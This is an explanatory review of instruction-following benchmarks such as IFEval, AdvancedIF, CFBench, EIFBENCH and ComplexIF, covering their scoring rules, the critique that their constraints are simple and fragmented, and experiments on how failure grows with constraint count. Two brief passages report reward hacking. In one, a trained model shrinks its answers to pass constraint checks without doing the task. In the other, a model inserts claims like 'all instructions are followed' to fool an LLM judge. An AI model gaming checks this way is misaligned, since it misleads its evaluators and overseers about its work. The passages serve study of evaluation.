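# Why instruction-following benchmarks with simple, separate constraints miss the complexity of real tasks

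## How instruction-following benchmarks work

An instruction-following benchmark is a set of requests to a language model, each with explicit requirements for the answer, plus a method for checking whether the answer meets them. Developers use these benchmarks to compare models and guide training, and most publish a score when they release a model. The best-known is IFEval, which researchers at Google introduced in November 2023. Critics argue that IFEval and similar benchmarks test shallow, unrelated requirements, so a high score does not show how a model will handle realistic work.

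### Constraints and tasks

A constraint is one requirement on the answer, such as a word limit, a required heading, a tone or a term to avoid. The task is whatever the user wants done. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to summarise a business document in under 100 words. The summary is the task and the word limit is the constraint. A model can succeed at either without the other, for example by writing an accurate summary of 140 words or an 80-word summary with the wrong profit figure.

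Researchers disagree on whether "instruction following" means only satisfying constraints or also performing the task. Purpura and colleagues want to measure compliance on its own, so that a model's weakness in some subject doesn't lower its score. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying the constraints while still performing the task. A program that counts words can grade a summary with a word limit under the narrow definition, but under the broad one a person or a model has to read the summary.

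Experiments have shown that the quality of answers can rise while compliance with constraints falls, and the reverse. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which the user had given the model a role, such as data scientist. They ran every request with and without the role, keeping the task and constraints the same. The role cut the share of answers that met every constraint by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Yet a language model used as a grader gave higher scores for expert depth with the role in seven of the eight. For GPT-5.4, compliance fell by 20 points while the depth score rose by almost 8. Depth scores depend on the grader, though graders from three other model families also gave higher depth scores with the role.

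Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for passing constraint checks. The reward rose to its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some answers contained little except the required words, so they passed every check without doing the task.

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval to avoid problems with existing ways of grading. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a different panel may reach a different result. Grading by a language model is fast but may be biased or wrong. IFEval therefore uses only verifiable constraints, which a short program can check with certainty. A required length of 450 words qualifies because a program can count words, but "write with a funny tone" is excluded because there is no exact test for it. Any laboratory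 can run the same program on the same answer and get the same result, at almost no cost.

The benchmark has 25 types of verifiable constraint. Some concern length, such as at least, around or at most a given number of words or sentences. Some concern wording, such as including a keyword, avoiding one, or using a certain letter a given number of times. Others concern layout or punctuation, such as putting a title in double angle brackets, formatting the output as JSON, writing entirely in capitals, or using no commas. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and then to vary the phrasing, before checking and editing every prompt by hand. Of the resulting 541 prompts, about 56% carry one constraint, 33% two and 11% three, for a total of 834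 constraints, or 1.54 per prompt.

IFEval tests compliance only in a narrow sense and doesn't grade the task itself. In one of its published examples, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer to include the keys "Name", "Location" and "Year" and to be under 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so an answer with the wrong name or without the keys would pass. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a more extreme case, a request for a story with a condition on how often the letter "i" appears. A one-letter answer would satisfy that condition.

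Even a check for an exact phrase can fail an answer that most people would accept. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every answer twice. Strict scoring checks the answer as it stands. Loose scoring checks eight versions: the original and those made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. Removing the first line gets rid of openings like "Sure, here it is". It can also turn a real failure into a pass if that line put the answer over a word limit, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

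### Prompt-level and constraint-level pass rates

Once a prompt carries several constraints, the benchmark needs a rule for adding up the verdicts. Let $N$ be the number of prompts and $m_i$ the number of constraints on prompt $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ equal 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets its constraint number $j$ and 0 if it does not. The prompt-level pass rate, which *IFHierBench* (2026) defines in equivalent symbols, is the share of prompts whose answer meets every constraint:

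$$\text{prompt-level pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(s_{i1} \times s_{i2} \times \dots \times s_{i m_i}\right)$$

The product equals 1 only if all its factors do, so one miss fails the whole prompt. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of single constraints met, over all prompts:

$$\text{constraint-level pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(s_{i1} + s_{i2} + \dots + s_{i m_i}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

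A test might have three prompts: one for a limerick in lowercase, one for a cover letter with a title and no commas, and one for an essay of at least 400 words that mentions "harbour" twice and ends with a fixed phrase. Together they contain six constraints. Model A uses a comma in the letter and omits the essay's closing phrase. It meets four of the six constraints (67%), but only the limerick meets all its constraints, so the prompt-level pass rate is 33%. Model B gets the limerick and the letter right but misses two constraints in the essay, so its constraint-level and prompt-level rates are both 67%. If B also missed the essay's third constraint, its constraint-level rate would fall to 50%, while its prompt-level rate would stay at 67%. The prompt-level rate can therefore be higher than the constraint-level rate, although in published IFEval results it is usually lower.

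*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports raw counts for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which passed 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%) and 647 of the 834 constraints (77.6%). The 187 missed constraints were spread across 161 prompts, so at least 135 of those prompts failed on only one constraint. The prompt pass rate is the relevant figure for a user who needs an answer that is usable as it is, while the constraint pass rate is more useful to a developer who wants to find out which kinds of constraint a model misses.

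Papers use different names for these rates. Zhou and colleagues call the constraint-level rate "instruction-level accuracy," and other researchers refer to hard and soft satisfaction rates. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level" for a third quantity, the average share of constraints that each answer meets.

IFEval yields four scores per model because each rate has a strict and a loose form. The table gives percentages. The figures for PaLM 2 S and GPT-4 are the original baselines from Zhou and colleagues, and the others come from *STAIF* (2026), a paper on a training method.

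| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Constraint-level, strict | Constraint-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 |

A developer could truthfully give GPT-4.1 a score of 87.8 or of 93.2.

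### IFEval scores in 2026

Leading models from around the start of 2026 score in the low to mid 90s. Alibaba Cloud's published comparison for its Qwen3.5 models lists GPT-5.2 at 94.8, Kimi K2.5 at 93.9, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.5, the largest Qwen3.5 at 92.6 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 90.9. Much smaller models are close behind. The Qwen team reports 91.5 for a version with 9 billion parameters and 89.8 for one with 4 billion. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 86.9 for Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, which is higher than any of GPT-4's four scores from 2023. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) had already called the test "quickly saturated" when it introduced IFBench, a harder successor with new types of constraint.

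These scores are hard to compare across reports. Qwen reports 95.0 for its 27-billion-parameter model, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another model family, gives 88.0 for the same model. For the 9-billion version, the scores are 91.5 and 84.3. The Apertus tests used the strict prompt-level rate and switched off "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Differences in such settings probably explain the seven-point gap, which is wider than the whole spread among the five flagships in Alibaba's comparison. Reports also differ in which rates they give. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages the two strict rates, while *Jais 3* (2026) reports both rates, strict and loose. The check itself is repeatable, as Zhou and colleagues wanted, because it returns the same result for the same answer every time. But laboratories produce the answers under different settings, so a difference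 of two or three points between leading models in different reports means very little.

None of these comparisons includes the flagship models of late 2026. Qwen's August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8 lists IFBench but not IFEval under general capabilities, a hint that at least one developer no longer relies on IFEval.

### Rubric items and LLM judges

A short program cannot check many ordinary requirements, such as whether a letter sounds friendly or whether a revised plan is still consistent with something the user said six messages earlier. For these, researchers write rubric items, which are yes-or-no criteria in plain language. An LLM judge, which is a language model, then reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.

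*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark of this kind, built at Meta. Human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 items for each. Of the prompts, 402 are single requests that combine at least six instructions about tone, format, length, things to avoid and the like. Another 736 are conversations, about eight turns long on average, in which earlier instructions still apply at the end. The remaining 507 test whether the model follows its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each rubric item separately, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes them all, so the reported score is a prompt-level pass rate.

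One example of the format is a seven-item rubric that He and colleagues used to train their own judge. The user asks for hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The items include whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, whether each trail name is in a bold, italic and underlined header, whether the hikes are ordered from shortest to longest, and whether the answer replaces two trails from the previous turn with new ones. The model's answer passed six items and failed the one on headers, which were bold but not italic or underlined. It would therefore fail under AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing rule.

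A rubric like this covers more of the task than IFEval does, since a one-letter answer would fail most of it. But it doesn't test whether the answer is correct. The items on hiking times check that the times are present, in the right order and in the right format, so an answer with invented times could pass all of them. He et al. deliberately steered their prompts away from factual knowledge to focus on instruction following.

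GPT-5 scored highest in the tests at 77.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (74.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.4%), Claude 4 Sonnet (63.8%) and GPT-4.1 (62.9%), all models from 2025. Single requests were the easiest of the three categories, and GPT-5 passed 86.9% of them, compared with about 73% in each of the other two. The prompt writers kept only prompts that a model had failed during the writing process, so the scores reflect performance on hard cases and don't estimate how often a model fails ordinary users.

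Using a judge reintroduces the problems that Zhou and colleagues had set out to avoid. Its verdicts only partly agree with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement). It can also be misled by an answer that claims to follow the instructions, which would not affect a program that counts commas. In early training runs, the model that He and colleagues were training began to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers and received undeserved rewards.

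He et al. ran Llama 4 Maverick on both benchmarks. It scored 89.9 on IFEval, averaged over strict and loose results, and 51.4 on AdvancedIF. This large difference does not by itself prove that IFEval has the wrong kind of constraint, because an AdvancedIF prompt also has several times as many requirements, all of which the answer must meet, and its writers selected it for being difficult.

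## What the critique claims and which benchmarks it fits

Critics of IFEval want more than longer lists of requirements. They object to the kind of constraint it contains and to the way its prompts combine them. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CCR-Bench*, gave the fullest version of this complaint in March 2026, when they introduced a benchmark of their own. They call the constraints in current benchmarks "often simple and fragmented, lacking the structural complexity found in real-world scenarios", and add that these benchmarks fail to cover realistic uses systematically. As an argument, the critique runs as follows:

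1. The constraints in existing benchmarks are simple.
2. They are fragmented and sit on a single level.
3. Real instructions have structure and belong to a particular setting.
4. So a good score on these benchmarks does not show that a model can follow real instructions.

To support the conclusion, critics must also show that a model's skill at meeting word limits doesn't reliably predict its skill at structured work. If it did, a simple test would be a useful guide to structured work even if it barely resembled that work.

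### Simple, fragmented and single-level

These words describe different properties, and a set of constraints can have one without the others.

A constraint is simple if a reader can tell whether an answer meets it without doing any of the task, as with a word limit or a required keyword. "Recommend only treatments that the attached guideline allows for this patient" is not simple, because the reader has to work through the guideline to check it.

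Constraints are fragmented if the user could add or remove any of them without changing what the others require. Fragmented constraints can still make each other harder to satisfy. For example, a 50-word limit makes it harder to fit in ten required keywords, but it doesn't change which keywords the user wants.

A set of constraints is single-level if every constraint applies to the whole answer and all of them apply at once. A request for an introduction under 50 words and a conclusion that contains a question is fragmented but not single-level, since each constraint applies to only one part of the answer.

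Suppose a user asks for a packing list with a title of exactly four words and as many items as the title has words. Both constraints are simple, because a program can check them by counting. They are not fragmented, though, because if the user changes the title length to six words, the list also needs six items.

In the reverse case, a tenant might ask for a lease summary that names the clause likely to cost the most and points out any deadline that falls on a public holiday. Neither constraint is simple, because checking either one means reading the lease closely. But they are fragmented, because the tenant could drop one without changing the other.

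### From CFBench to CCR-Bench

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the word "fragmented" with a different emphasis in *CFBench*. They criticized earlier evaluations for focusing on "fragmented constraints or narrow scenarios", and their main concern was coverage. Some benchmarks tested only one type of constraint, others tested only what a program could check, and few drew on the range of things that users ask for.

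To fix this, they built a broader benchmark, starting with 800,000 queries from the logs of language-model websites and over 300,000 examples from standard language-processing tasks. They extracted about 5,000 distinct constraints, which experts sorted into 10 categories and 25 subcategories. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts in Chinese, with an average of 4.24 constraints each. Half the prompts come from everyday and professional scenarios and half from language-processing tasks. GPT-4o judges every answer against a checklist.

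Zhang and colleagues report the prompt-level pass rate and the average share of constraints that each answer meets. They also propose a more lenient score, on the grounds that users care about some requirements more than others. An answer passes if it meets every primary requirement and its average $A$ on the secondary ones satisfies

$$0.5 + 0.5A > 0.8,$$

which means that it must meet more than 60% of them.

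DeepSeek-R1 came first among the models tested, all from early 2025 or before. It met 90.8% of the constraints on average but satisfied only 69.9% of the prompts in full, or 78.3% under the lenient rule. GPT-4o satisfied 65.3% in full. DeepSeek-R1's prompt-level rate was 52.4% on the harder half of the benchmark and 87.4% on the easier half. Part of that gap exists because Zhang and colleagues put prompts in the hard half when several models struggled with them. The benchmark also includes 227 contradictory constraints, such as a request for a short quatrain of 1,000 words. No answer can satisfy both sides, so these items test how a model handles a conflict rather than how well it follows a list.

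*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses its criticism on tasks rather than constraints. It argues that prompts in most earlier benchmarks contained a single task, whereas an automated workflow may involve preparing data, running a model on it and writing a report. Each of its 1,000 prompts therefore contains between 6 and 12 tasks, with an average of 8.24 tasks and 74 constraints. The prompts are built on plain text (450), conversations between two people (450) and group conversations (100). Language models generated most of the extra tasks and constraints, and three annotators removed redundant or impossible ones.

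The 18 models tested, again from 2025 or before, met many single constraints but seldom met all the constraints in a task. On the plain-text prompts, GPT-4o met 65.2% of the constraints on average and fully completed 24.8% of the tasks, the highest task score in that group. The models almost never satisfied a whole prompt. In the two-person conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each fully satisfied two of the 450 prompts (0.44%), GPT-4o satisfied one, and the other models satisfied none.

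These near-zero scores are weak evidence about structure, because the number of constraints alone is enough to produce them. A model that met each of 74 constraints independently with a probability of 99% would satisfy only $0.99^{74}$, or about 48%, of the prompts. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, add to the problem, since one wrong verdict out of 74 can fail a perfect answer. Its verdicts agreed with those of human graders at a kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. EIFBENCH's tasks are also not very tightly connected. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the links between them could be stronger, for instance through steps that depend on a condition.

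Xue and colleagues make structure central to the critique. They list three gaps in existing work: benchmarks treat content and format as independent, they rarely require planning, conditional steps or tool use, and they draw on general or simplified scenarios. They credit CFBench and ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark, with exploring how constraints combine, but still conclude that the field mostly makes prompts harder by adding one small constraint to another. This criticism extends to CFBench, although Zhang and colleagues had criticized earlier benchmarks in similar terms.

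### Six benchmarks compared

Anyone can test the critique's first two claims by reading the benchmarks' prompts. Three other benchmarks come up repeatedly in the dispute, in addition to IFEval, CFBench and EIFBENCH.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a basic request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five, to find where a model fails. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Only 85 of the 820 prompts mix different types of constraint. Programs check some answers and GPT-4 judges the rest. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 met every constraint in 84.7% of prompts with one constraint and 61.9% of those with five, while the small model Vicuna-7B dropped from 60.8% to 23.9%.

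*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. The easy half comes from an earlier collection, and subject experts wrote the hard half, which spans 72 domains and averages 6.29 questions per instruction. GPT-4 answers the questions, and the reported score is the percentage of constraints met. The best model, also a version of GPT-4 (November 2023), reached 89.4%. Scores were lowest on constraints about numbers and language use. Nearly all the models did about equally well across the seven subject areas of the hard half, so for them the subject mattered less than the type of constraint.

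*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which includes sequences, conditions and nested structures.

The table compares all six. The averages for IFEval, FollowBench, InFoBench and ComplexBench are those that Purpura and colleagues compiled.

| Benchmark | Average constraints per prompt | How they are joined | Source of the prompts | Checker |
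|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.54 | All at once, nearly always on the whole answer | Base requests plus random constraints, rephrased by a model and edited by hand | Program |
| FollowBench | 3.00 | All at once, one more at each level | Existing datasets and online questions, with constraints added by models and people | Program or GPT-4 |
| InFoBench | 4.50 | Mostly all at once, some on parts of the answer | Earlier collection (easy half) and subject experts (hard half) | GPT-4 |
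| CFBench | 4.24 | Mostly all at once, some on parts of the answer | User logs and language-processing tasks, with constraints added by models and annotators | GPT-4o |
| ComplexBench | 4.19 | All at once, in sequence, by condition, or nested | Annotators working from real requests and older benchmarks | Program and LLM judge |
| EIFBENCH | 74.01, over 8.24 tasks | Tasks in parallel, in sequence, by condition, or nested, with weak links | Existing datasets, real conversations and generated ones, expanded by models | GPT-4o |

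The counts are only roughly comparable because IFEval counts explicit rules about the answer, while one of InFoBench's questions, whether the text is a questionnaire at all, tests the task itself.

The critique fits IFEval closely. Its constraints are added at random, so a user could usually remove any of them without affecting the rest. Small exceptions include a constraint that fixes the first word of a particular paragraph and one that requires two steps in order, repeating the request and then answering it. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that they thought were either easy to verify or common in practice. They also planned to make later versions "more related to real-world applications", which conceded part of the critique before anyone had made it.

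The critique fits FollowBench less well. FollowBench adds constraints one by one, but they are not all simple. Some add background to a question about working from home, such as the fact that the user has a small child, and a judge has to decide whether the advice takes it into account. The constraints are not all fragmented either. One prompt requires a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation" and then limits each explanation to 20 words, so the word limit depends on the table.

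Much the same is true of InFoBench. In one of its hard prompts, the user asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with the customer's number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Most of these constraints apply to single reviews, and the summary depends on what the reviews say. Wen and colleagues nevertheless list InFoBench as having only constraints that apply all at once. *TOWER* (2024), a proposal for weighting requirements by importance, uses GPT-4-Turbo to arrange InFoBench's questions into trees. This suggests some hierarchy exists, although a model told to produce a tree will usually produce one. InFoBench's scoring, however, counts every question equally, so an answer loses no more for omitting the summary's main point than for making the summary three sentences long.

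CFBench also has this kind of structure. One prompt about the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump requires the cause in JSON, the course of events in three sentences and a short poem at the end, with a limit of 500 words for most of the answer. These constraints apply at more than one level and compete for space. Still, the model that wrote many of CFBench's constraints was told to take a simple seed question and add one or more constraints from a list, which is the method that Xue and colleagues criticise.

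The critique fits ComplexBench worst. Only 475 of its 1,150 prompts are flat lists, and its scoring accounts for which constraints depend on others. A critic who says in 2026 that existing benchmarks lack structure has to make an exception for ComplexBench. The critique partly fits EIFBENCH, which has several levels but only loose connections among its tasks.

### Objections to the critique

These criticisms usually come from papers that introduce a new benchmark and so need to show what earlier ones lack. What they find lacking varies by paper. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against habits models acquire in training, and says in its related-work section that no earlier benchmark does exactly that. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which covers Chinese and English prompts with images, criticizes earlier benchmarks for focusing on English, and criticizes CFBench for relying on an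 LLM judge.

Some descriptions of older work are also wrong. Zou and colleagues class IFEval and InFoBench as single-constraint benchmarks, although many prompts in both have more than one constraint. Zhang and colleagues say FollowBench has 75 mixed prompts, but it has 85. Xue and colleagues cite a different study of instruction following for IFEval and an image-editing benchmark for ComplexBench. These errors don't refute the critique, which anyone can check against the prompts, but they are a good reason to check what one benchmark's paper says about another benchmark.

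Researchers who were not promoting a benchmark also support the critique. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), a UTU Team paper on a training method, finds that existing studies mostly expect a model to satisfy all constraints at the same time. It makes a similar point about Tülu 3, a published training recipe that uses only IFEval-style constraints. The UTU Team has some stake in the critique, because its method is meant to handle sequences and conditions.

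A stronger objection is that a narrow test may suit a narrow purpose. Zhou and colleagues wanted to see which types of instruction models tend to miss, and separate constraints make that easy to see. Purpura and colleagues go further and criticise InFoBench for tying its constraints too closely to the task. They want constraints that suit any task, which is nearly the opposite of what Xue and colleagues want. Both views have merit. If a model fills in a medical form incorrectly, a realistic test will detect the failure but may not show whether the model misread the patient's notes or ignored the form's rules.

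*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) shows how a narrow test can reveal a loss that a single score for overall quality could hide. The study compared ways of selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. Selection improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full data did better on IFEval.

Even as a narrow test, FollowBench only partly achieves its purpose, which is to find the number of constraints at which a model breaks down. After GPT-4 failed with a given number of constraints, it failed again with more constraints only 42.2% of the time, so there was often no clear breaking point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the number of constraints. Chance variation between answers, or constraints that happen to make a request clearer, could also explain the result.

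The defence also applies only when a test is used for the purpose it was built for. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, uses IFEval as its measure of instruction-following capability, with no second test for structured requests. The critique is aimed at this inference from IFEval scores to general instruction-following capability.

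How bad the inference is depends partly on whose instructions the score is supposed to represent. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 requests from ordinary users of a large chat service and 300 from business and research users. The ordinary requests were mostly simple in structure, and existing benchmarks already covered the ways they combined constraints. The professional requests included conditions and nesting.

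## How failure grows with the number of constraints, and when constraints interfere

A flat list of simple constraints gets harder to satisfy as it grows, and the critique of IFEval depends partly on why. If a model's result on ten constraints follows from its results on each one, a benchmark with one or two constraints per prompt already provides the relevant information. But such a benchmark misses some of the difficulty of longer lists if constraints affect one another.

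### The independence model

Suppose a model meets constraint number $i$ with probability $p_i$, and meeting one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability that an answer meets all $n$ constraints is then the product

$$P(\text{all } n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If every $p_i$ is 0.9, a model meets all the constraints in a seven-constraint prompt with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. It therefore fails more than half of these prompts, even though it handles each constraint as well as it did in a short list. To pass 90% of prompts with ten constraints, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

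Real results can depart from this model in two ways. Extra constraints may lower the probability of meeting each one. For example, a language model might meet a word limit 99% of the time when it is the only constraint, but 70% of the time when there are nine others. Failures may also cluster, for instance because one wrong sentence count breaks two constraints. Researchers can detect falling probabilities by comparing a constraint's pass rate alone with its pass rate in a list. They can detect clustering by comparing the prompt-level pass rate with the product of the individual constraints' pass rates in the same lists.

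### The same task with one to ten constraints

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 tasks from IFEval and gives each between one and ten constraints, so the task stays the same as constraints are added. A program checks every constraint. The researchers kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely met even alone, and combined only compatible ones.

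The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show the pattern clearly. The table gives percentages. The fourth column is the independence model's prediction, which is the third column raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Pass rate with one constraint | Constraint-level rate with ten | Predicted prompt-level rate with ten | Actual prompt-level rate with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
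| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 98 | 82 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 92 | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 6 | 2 |

The predictions are close, but most are slightly too high, as expected from a calculation that treats all constraints as equally hard. For example, if two constraints have rates of 100% and 50%, multiplying the rates gives 50%, but squaring their average of 75% gives 56%.

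Harada and colleagues did the calculation more carefully for six of the models, using a separate rate for each type of constraint. The product of these rates differed from the true prompt-level rate by an average of 2 percentage points when the rates were measured in lists of ten constraints, but by 34 points when each constraint was measured on its own. So failures hardly clustered in the same prompts, but each constraint became harder to meet when combined with others.

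They also found that the number of constraints was enough to predict the pass rate. A logistic regression with the count as its only input came within about 10 points of the actual rate on combinations of constraints it was not fitted on. It was less reliable for lists longer than those it was fitted on. When fitted on prompts with up to five constraints, its predictions for prompts with ten were off by 15 points on average.

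The rates may fall because the model loses track of a long list of constraints, or because the task itself gets harder. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that most experiments cannot separate the two, because all the constraints apply to the same text. A word limit, a paragraph count and a ban on commas each rule out some answers, so every new constraint leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others.

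To avoid this, Kutomanov used meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another, so that following one rule never affects the next. GPT-4o mini still got worse as the rules multiplied. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Adding rules therefore lowers accuracy even when the rules don't interact, at least for this small model from 2024. But the decline became noticeable only at far more than ten rules, which suggests that much of the fall in ManyIFEval comes from constraints interfering with each other within one text. The comparison is rough, because replacing words is much easier than, say, writing an exact number of sentences.

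*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested the most constraints, asking 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them. This test has the problem Kutomanov describes, because every additional keyword has to fit into the same coherent report.

### When one bad pair looks like an effect of the count

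Harada and colleagues built a second benchmark, StyleMBPP, which adds one to six style rules to 500 short Python problems. The rules require an MIT licence notice, two-space indentation, a description in every function, a certain way of writing comparisons, variable names of at least three characters, and lines of at most 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the line limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% when all six applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. GPT-4o showed no such drop and satisfied all six rules in 68% of its answers.

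The licence notice is a plausible cause, because its sentences run well past 79 characters unless the model breaks them into shorter lines. A list of $n$ rules drawn at random from a pool of $N$ contains any given pair with probability

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With a pool of six rules, the licence and the line limit would appear together in 7% of prompts with two rules, 20% with three, 40% with four, 67% with five and 100% with six. A model that made no mistakes except that it could never satisfy both together would pass 93%, 80%, 60%, 33% and 0% of the prompts, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%.

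Any other incompatible pair would produce the same figures, so they don't prove that the licence notice caused the failures. But they show that a pass rate can fall smoothly as the number of constraints grows even when a single conflict causes most of the failures, because a longer list is more likely to contain that conflict. The success of Harada and colleagues' regression is therefore weak evidence that constraints don't interfere.

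### Up to twelve constraints on newer models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on lists of one to twelve constraints. A program checked all 36 constraint types. Some are much harder than IFEval's, such as writing an essay without a certain letter, making each sentence longer than the last, or including a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Before testing, a program rejected lists that no answer could satisfy, including about 98% of random draws at twelve constraints.

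GPT-5.5 did best, and its prompt-level pass rate first dropped below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. None of the researchers who varied the number of constraints tested the flagship models of late 2026.

The single rates fell too. Averaged over all models, the constraint-level rate with $k$ constraints was close to

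$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each additional constraint cost about 8% of the previous rate. Structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost ground twice as fast as constraints on wording. Models had the most trouble with rules that they had to keep track of throughout the answer, such as never repeating a word. They coped well with one-off decisions, such as including a required word.

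To find out whether failures cluster, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, separately for each model and list length. The average was 0.067, where 0 means that the two failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. The few high values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an acrostic and a required sentence count both fail if the model writes one sentence too many.

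### ComplexIF

Researchers can also screen out impossible requests by checking that a strong model can answer them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark released in November 2026. They took requests from three older datasets and had a language model remove all the constraints, leaving only the task. A second model, playing the user, then turned each task into a conversation of 4 to 10 user turns. The researchers placed one to three constraints from the test set of IFBench, the harder successor to IFEval, in different turns. Only the final answer is scored, and it must satisfy all the constraints.

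GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote up to eight final answers for each conversation. Xu and colleagues kept the conversation only if at least one answer met every constraint. They capped each constraint type at 50 tasks to balance the set, which left 1,245 tasks with 2,132 constraints. These tasks form the verifiable split, in which a program checks everything. A separate rubric split has 1,471 tasks with about seven rubric items each, such as keeping a persona or addressing a certain audience.

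Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models on the verifiable split, at 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The table gives percentages for four of the models and the average of all 14. The last column is the independence model's prediction, which is the cube of the constraint-level rate. In the bottom row, it is the average of the 14 cubes.

| Model | Prompt-level, one constraint | Prompt-level, two | Prompt-level, three | Constraint-level, three | Predicted prompt-level, three |
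|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 60.5 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 42.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 1.9 |
| Average of 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 37.6 | 6.2 |

The average model fails two-thirds of the tasks with a single constraint, so most of the difficulty is present before any constraints combine. The hardest constraint is to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31.

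Other failures come from small slips. One task required the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a poem in which one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the program rejected it.

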